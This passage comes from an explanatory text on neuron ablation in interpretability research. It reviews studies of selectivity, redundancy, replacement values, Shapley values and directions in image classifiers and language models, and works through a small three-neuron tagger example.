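Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, did include a random control. They instructed LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, to reply with one of six emotions, and found a direction in each layer's activations that distinguished that emotion from the others. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by how strongly its output weights push along that direction. They then zeroed the highest-scoring neurons in each of the 28 layers and measured how strongly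 the model's activations still pointed in the emotion's direction.

The measure fell sharply when they removed two neurons per layer (56 in all), and again at four per layer. It then levelled off quickly, even though they removed up to 128 per layer (3,584 in all). Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, averaged over ten random choices.

Part of the early drop is expected, because Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by their contribution to the quantity they then measured. The entity tagger's sensitivity scores had the same problem. Wang and colleagues did not report whether the damaged model's replies sounded less angry or sad, so the result concerns the model's internal activations rather than its text. They report that adding activity to selected neurons and attention components produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies, as judged mainly by another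 language model. This shows that those components can produce emotional text, but not that they are normally necessary for it. Wang and colleagues say that Jaewook Lee and others (2025) had earlier masked "emotion neurons" in tests of recognising emotions and found only inconsistent or trivial changes, which they attribute to redundancy.

The levelling-off has two possible explanations. The lower-ranked neurons may contribute almost nothing, in which case removing thousands more should make little difference. Or they may contribute something, but later layers compensate for their removal by contributing more in the same direction, which would be an example of preemption.

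An experimenter could separate the two by running the damaged model twice, first letting the later layers react freely, then replacing what each later layer adds with what it added in the intact model. If the emotion measure falls further in the second run, the later layers were compensating in the first. Wang and colleagues let the whole model react, so their curve can't show how much compensation occurred.

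In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) looked for neurons that respond to semantic roles, such as the agent who performs an action or the time when it happens. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, zeroed the weights of the neurons selective for a role, and then trained each model to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?". This is a retraining test, since the other neurons could adapt to the removal. The table shows the percentage-point change in the model's score on questions about the role whose neurons were removed.

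| Neurons removed | 0.4 million parameters | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that time neurons matter at every model size, while agent neurons help small models and interfere in larger ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the test seems to have been very small, since all the percentages fit 104 questions about agents and 41 about time, each marked right or wrong. If so, each model answered only one or two fewer questions correctly without its time neurons, which could easily be chance. The intact models also did badly. The largest scored about 10% on agent questions before ablation and 24% after, so we can learn little from the ablation about how a competent model handles agents.

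Griffiths and Musolesi report that the harm from removing agent neurons also shrank or reversed as model size increased in two GPT-2 models and three Pythia models, which are existing open language models. They used five random seeds for each model and removed random neurons as a control. This makes the trend for agents more credible than the 14.4-point jump, which came from one run. The finding about time neurons still depends on single runs.

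## When an ablation result justifies giving a neuron a function

Neuron 10 in the entity tagger responds only to the label B-MISC. Calling it a detector of miscellaneous names assumes that a neuron's responses indicate what the network would lose without it. Researchers have tested this assumption most directly in image classifiers, with results that at first seemed contradictory.

### Selectivity and damage in image classifiers

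In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues scored how selective each unit was, then removed it alone and measured how much the network's error rose on test images. In the convolutional networks they used, a "unit" is a filter, which looks for the same small pattern at every position in the image. Their score compares the unit's mean activation on its favourite class with its mean on all the other classes:

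selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. A unit with mean responses of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues found little evidence that more selective units are more important to a network. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in networks that classify handwritten digits. In networks that classify small photographs into ten categories (the CIFAR-10 data set), it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The researchers concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could be a misleading way to understand a network.

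The score is an imperfect measure of information. A unit that is fully active for five of ten classes and inactive for the rest scores only 0.38, although it halves the number of possible classes. Morcos and colleagues recognised this problem and got similar results with mutual information. The score also ignores the size of the signal. Means of 0.009 and 0.001 give 0.8 again, but such a weak signal can hardly affect the next layer unless the weights are very large. The entity tagger's sensitivity score, by contrast, includes the weight.

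In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the single removals but measured accuracy on each class separately. Their main network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

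The two sets of results are compatible because a class that makes up 1/365 of the test has almost no influence on the average. A loss of 23 points on youth hostels lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Similarly, the entity tagger's overall accuracy hardly changed when performance on the targeted labels fell, because those labels were rare.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the effect of removing a unit, however. If removal spoiled 5% of the answers and corrected another 5% at random, the worst-hit class would typically lose six or seven percentage points with the 200 test images per class that Zhou and colleagues had. Chance can't explain losses of 23 or 50 points, or why the classes harmed by removing the bed unit were the ones with beds in them. Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from a unit's responses, which class its removal would harm most.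 On units from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right about 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess.

A selective unit isn't reliably important, even for a single class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the damage that ablating it does to the worst-hit class. Some selective units were critical for a class, but many were not. Measuring each class separately therefore settles part of the dispute, and shows that selectivity is much better evidence of which class a unit might affect than of how much the network depends on that unit.

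### Redundant units and differences between layers

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) suspected that removing neurons one at a time hid redundancy, so they removed them cumulatively. They trained dozens of small feedforward networks for each setting and ranked the neurons by their mutual information with the class.

When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons in each hidden layer separately by how informative they were, removing the most informative ones generally did the most harm, at least in networks whose activation function was ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. When they ranked all the hidden neurons in a digit-reading network together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing random ones. This doesn't show that informative neurons are unimportant, because the least informative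 neurons were mostly in the first layer, where they detect general features that the next layer needs for every class.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose that two first-layer neurons have information scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and ablating them causes losses of 5 and 6 points respectively, while two second-layer neurons have scores of 0.5 and 0.6 and losses of 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, ablating the neuron with the higher score causes the larger loss, but across all four neurons, higher scores tend to go with smaller losses.

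The paradox doesn't fully explain the earlier results, because Morcos and colleagues also checked the layers separately and found no positive relationship in the later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it. The two groups also removed neurons differently, one at a time in one case and cumulatively in the other.

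The cumulative removals revealed redundancy. In one 500-neuron layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. Removing any one of them would probably have had no noticeable effect.

They also describe a case in which a neuron matters without carrying any information by itself. Suppose that two neurons are each on half the time, and that an image belongs to class A when exactly one of them is on and to class B otherwise. The state of one neuron gives no information about the class, but the states of both determine it. A ranking by selectivity or mutual information would put both neurons last, even though a network that relied on them would fall to chance accuracy if it lost either one.

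### Training networks without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed how much selectivity a network learned, instead of removing units afterwards. They trained image classifiers to minimise

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

where a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Penalising it raised test accuracy by more than two points in a network trained on Tiny ImageNet. In one trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce mean selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 for a loss of about two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every model.

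A network trained with the penalty could keep the same selectivity by spreading it over combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity, and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity in those combinations too.

So these networks did not need highly selective units in their hidden layers. But a network trained under a penalty is a different network from one trained without it, as with the retrained taggers earlier, and an ordinary network may still rely on the selective units it happened to learn.

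Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in a 50-layer image classifier as it trained on ImageNet. In the early and intermediate layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the data and then fell. Penalising selectivity from the start made the final network significantly worse, while penalising it only from the fifth pass onward made little difference. Removing selective units also did more harm early in training than later, although at every stage it did less harm than removing random units from the same layers. In the last group of layers, selective units remained important throughout training.

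Ranadive and colleagues suggest that many selective units in the finished network are left over from early training. If so, a neuron may respond strongly to a label because of a function it had earlier in training but has since lost, and ablating it after training would reveal no function.

### Four claims about a neuron

A sentence such as "this neuron detects people's names" can make any of four claims, and each requires different evidence.

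| Claim | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron carries information about the label | Predict the label from the neuron's activation on new data | Whether the model uses the information |
| The model uses the neuron for the label | Change the activation and see whether the label's score moves as predicted | Whether the model could manage without it |
| The model needs the neuron | Remove it, leave all the weights unchanged, and test each label | Which information the model lost |
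| The neuron does nothing else | Measure the effect on other labels, other kinds of sentence and other tasks | Functions that no test covered |

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain the difference between carrying information and using it with the example of block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't use that information. On their account, activity in a network represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences the network's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent that thing.

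The last condition suggests an experiment in which a neuron is set to a value it normally has in another context. If a neuron represents grammatical number, giving it its plural value after a singular subject should make the model choose a plural verb. This tests a specific prediction, whereas a general loss of accuracy could have many causes. Changing one neuron may not be enough to change the model's choice, though. In the three-neuron example from the first section, setting one neuron on "studied" to 0.5, its normal value on words that begin a person's name, raises the B-PER score from 0 to 2. The O score is 3.5, so the label stays correct, but the change in the B-PER score shows that this score depends on the neuron.

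A tagger can also use a neuron without needing it. On the "interventionist" account that Millière and Buckner adopt, one thing directly causes another if some change to the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. Each of the three neurons meets this condition even if we look only at the label. With one neuron held at zero, zeroing either of the others changes the label of "Marie" from B-PER to O. The intact tagger therefore uses all three, although it doesn't need any particular one.

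A neuron can have a function even if removing it does no harm. Removal measures the difference the neuron makes when all the others are present, and that difference can be zero because the others are enough. Similarly, a twin-engined aircraft can keep flying after either engine fails, even though both had been helping to keep it up. An experiment can also miss a function because it measured only overall accuracy or left out difficult cases, such as sentences with intervening nouns in a test of the number neurons. To argue that a neuron has no function, an experimenter should record scores for every label and remove the neuron together with its likely substitutes.

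If removing a neuron lowers accuracy on a label, the tagger needs the neuron for that label, but the neuron may not be specific to it. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units were important for most classes, others for particular classes, and others not at all. If removing a neuron lowers accuracy by about 20 points on every label, including B-PER, the tagger needs it for names, but it would be wrong to call it a name neuron.

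The claim that a neuron does nothing else is the hardest to support because it covers every possible use. The bed unit would look like a pure bedroom detector in a test containing only bedrooms and waterfalls. With 365 classes, it mattered even more for youth hostels than for bedrooms. The evidence supports "responds to beds, and matters most for scenes that contain them" better than "detects bedrooms".

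### What to put in place of a neuron's value

Some of the damage from an ablation can come from the replacement value itself. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes "deletion", the loss of information that the original value carried, from "spoofing", in which the replacement gives the network false information. A spoofing value may make one input look like another, or it may conflict with the other activations and produce a combination that did not occur in training, so the later layers had no reason to learn to handle it sensibly.

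Setting a neuron to zero can give the rest of the network either a false signal or a value it has never received. Zero is a normal value for a neuron that is off on most words, but on the first word of a name it falsely signals that no name has begun. If a neuron always stays near 0.8, the network has never received a zero from it.

The three-neuron example shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. Setting two of the neurons to zero changes the label for "Marie" to O. If the experimenter instead fixes them at 0.3 on every word, they still carry no information about where names begin. The score is then 4 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 4.4 on "Marie", which is above 3.5, and 4 × (0 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 2.4 on other words, which is below it. Every label is correct, though the tagger is less certain than before. The remaining neuron therefore still had enough information, and the wrong label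 after zeroing came from the false signal.

Researchers most often choose among these replacements:

- **Zero** is simple, but it may be an unusual value for the neuron.
- **The mean** removes the neuron's variation and preserves its average contribution. It depends on the reference data. In ordinary news text, where about 3.5% of words begin a person's name, the mean in the example is about 0.02, which works no better than zero. In a test set where half the words begin names, it is 0.25, which gives the right labels.
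- **A sampled value** comes from another input chosen at random. It is always a value the neuron really takes, but it may not fit the other activations.
- **A counterfactual value** comes from a matched input that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the same sentence with different names. It fits the other activations better, but someone has to design the pairs.
- **The optimal constant**, proposed by Li and Janson, is the fixed value that keeps the damaged model's predictions closest to those of the intact model.

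No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average than the optimal constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average harm can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. Any extra harm from using zero, the mean or a sampled value must therefore be spoofing.

Li and Janson measured this extra harm in GPT-2 small, a transformer language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". They ablated attention heads and feedforward blocks, which are much larger than single neurons. The table shows how much of the damage remained for the median component when they used the optimal constant instead.

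| Replacement | Damage remaining with the optimal constant |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11% |
| Sampled value | 18% |
| Mean | 33% |
| Counterfactual value | 89% |

For a typical component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing was therefore due to the inserted value. The choice of value also affected which components looked important. The ranking from zeroing correlated at 0.59 with the ranking from counterfactual values, compared with 0.91 for the ranking from the optimal constant.

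In their CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean did significantly more harm than zeroing them. One likely reason is that a ReLU unit is often exactly zero, so zero may be closer to what later layers normally receive than the mean, which the unit rarely outputs. Amjad and colleagues, however, found a few cases where the mean did slightly less harm. Because neither value is consistently less harmful, repeating an experiment with a different replacement is a sensible check. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero for its main results on language models, then repeats the experiment with the mean because zero has no special status as a neutral value.

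Because the optimal constant minimizes damage, it makes even more removals look harmless, which is a drawback when looking for redundant neurons. In the three-neuron example, with a well-chosen constant, the loss of two neurons goes undetected instead of one. The optimal constant gives a good estimate of how much a model loses without a neuron's information, but it is a poor test of whether the intact model was using the neuron.

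### One at a time, in order or in every combination

An experimenter also has to decide which other neurons are present when removing one. In the three-neuron example, three ways of doing this assign credit differently. Removing each neuron alone and replacing it with zero gives every neuron a credit of 0, because "Marie" keeps its label. Removing the neurons one after another gives all the credit to the second one removed, because the label changes at that point. Averaging each neuron's credit over all possible orders gives all three the same credit, which is their Shapley value.

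The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among its members. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the neurons in the set S are active. The value of neuron i in a network of n neurons is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain neuron i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S.

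In the example, let V be 1 if "Marie" gets the label B-PER and 0 if it doesn't. These are the four sets to which neuron 1 can be added:

| Neurons already active | V without neuron 1 | V with neuron 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neurons 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average gain is 0 for the empty set, 1 for the two sets with one neuron, and 0 for the set with two. The Shapley value is therefore (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the other two neurons also get 1/3, and the three values add up to the whole difference between the intact network and one with no active neurons.

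Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this to image classifiers, using the mean as the replacement value. They chose the Shapley value because it is the only way of dividing up performance that gives zero to a neuron that never changes the result, gives equal credit to interchangeable neurons, and adds up across performance measures. Because of this last property, when every class has the same number of test images, a neuron's value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for each class. An experimenter who reports only the overall value could therefore miss a neuron like the bed detector.

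Even a 50-neuron tagger has far too many subsets for an exact calculation. Researchers usually sample random orders of removal and average each neuron's effect across them. For that tagger, 1,000 orders would take about 50,000 test runs. In the three-neuron example, 1,000 orders would usually give an estimate within 0.03 of the true value of 1/3.

Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation needed for larger networks by ending each sequence of neuron removals once performance had collapsed, and by concentrating further samples on the neurons that might belong among the top 100. In a classifier with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples for each filter, while their method needed fewer than 10,000 for most.

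They then tested the ranking on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. This is strong evidence that the network depended on a small group of filters, but it doesn't show what any of them detected.

Despite taking every combination into account, the Shapley value conceals how the neurons work together. Suppose again that three neurons are interchangeable, but vary the number needed for the right label:

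| Neurons needed | Loss from removing one | Gain from having only one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Any two | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value is the same whether the neurons are complete substitutes or all indispensable. A study of redundancy needs to distinguish these cases, which it can do by reporting performance for groups of each size alongside the Shapley values.

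The Shapley value also gives equal weight to every group size. For a 50-neuron tagger, half of each neuron's value comes from comparisons in which fewer than 25 of the other 49 neurons are active. Networks this damaged may behave very differently from the intact one, and the values that replace the missing neurons may disrupt the rest of the network. A neuron's Shapley value can therefore include its effects in networks that never occur in normal use.

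### Single neurons, groups and directions

All these methods assume that single neurons are sensible parts to study. The alternative is to study groups of neurons, or directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons' activations.

Zhou and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that single units are worth studying. They applied a random rotation to a layer's units, removed one of the mixed coordinates, and reversed the rotation before passing the result on. Removing a real unit harmed its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. The results should have been similar if the network had treated all directions alike. *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes the meanings of individual hidden units using a systematic method called network dissection. Single units are also convenient to study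 because a researcher can examine each one's inputs and output weights, as Lakretz and colleagues did for the number neurons.

How much a network relies on single units depends partly on its training. When Zhou and colleagues added 50% dropout to the last convolutional layer, removing a unit there did much less harm to accuracy on any class. Dropout also left fewer units in that layer that matched a recognisable visual concept, and it lowered the network's accuracy by 2%.

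The case for directions starts from the fact that one neuron often helps represent several things. Millière and Buckner describe how a network can represent more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Removing either neuron would then damage more than one feature, so neither neuron would have a single function. Barrett and colleagues point to similar findings in animals, where neurons with clear preferences are relatively uncommon and neurons without them often carry much of the information needed for a task, especially as a group.

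Zhou and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle the question, because a random direction is a weak baseline for a trained unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, propose a fairer test. The experimenter finds the direction, or weighted combination of neurons, that responds most selectively to a feature such as curves, and compares the effect of removing it with that of removing single neurons selective for the same feature. If removing the direction does more harm in proportion to its selectivity, the network relies more on the combination than on the single neurons. For B-PER, the experimenter would compare removing the most selective single neuron with removing the most selective weighted combination of all 50.

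Iterative nullspace projection, which Millière and Buckner describe, can remove a property from all the neurons at once, as the test suggested earlier for the translation models requires. The experimenter trains a linear probe to detect the property, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this until new probes can no longer detect the property. In a related experiment, Ravfogel and others (2021) changed BERT's representation of a verb so that it wrongly indicated whether the verb was inside a relative clause. This affected subject–verb agreement as linguistic theory predicts, which is more informative than a general loss of accuracy.

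Removing a direction can also fail to reveal information that the network uses. In the example where the class depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is on, a linear probe can't identify the class, so there would be no direction to remove. Performance would stay the same, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network wasn't using the information. In that case, the experimenter has to treat the two neurons as a group.

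The best choice of parts may differ even within one LSTM tagger. The output layer only adds up weighted activations, so single neurons have no special role in it. Rotating the hidden state and adjusting the output weights to match would leave every label score unchanged. The gates, however, multiply each memory entry separately, so a rotation would change how the memory works. A single-neuron description therefore has a stronger basis as an account of how an LSTM stores information over several words than of how the output layer uses the hidden state.
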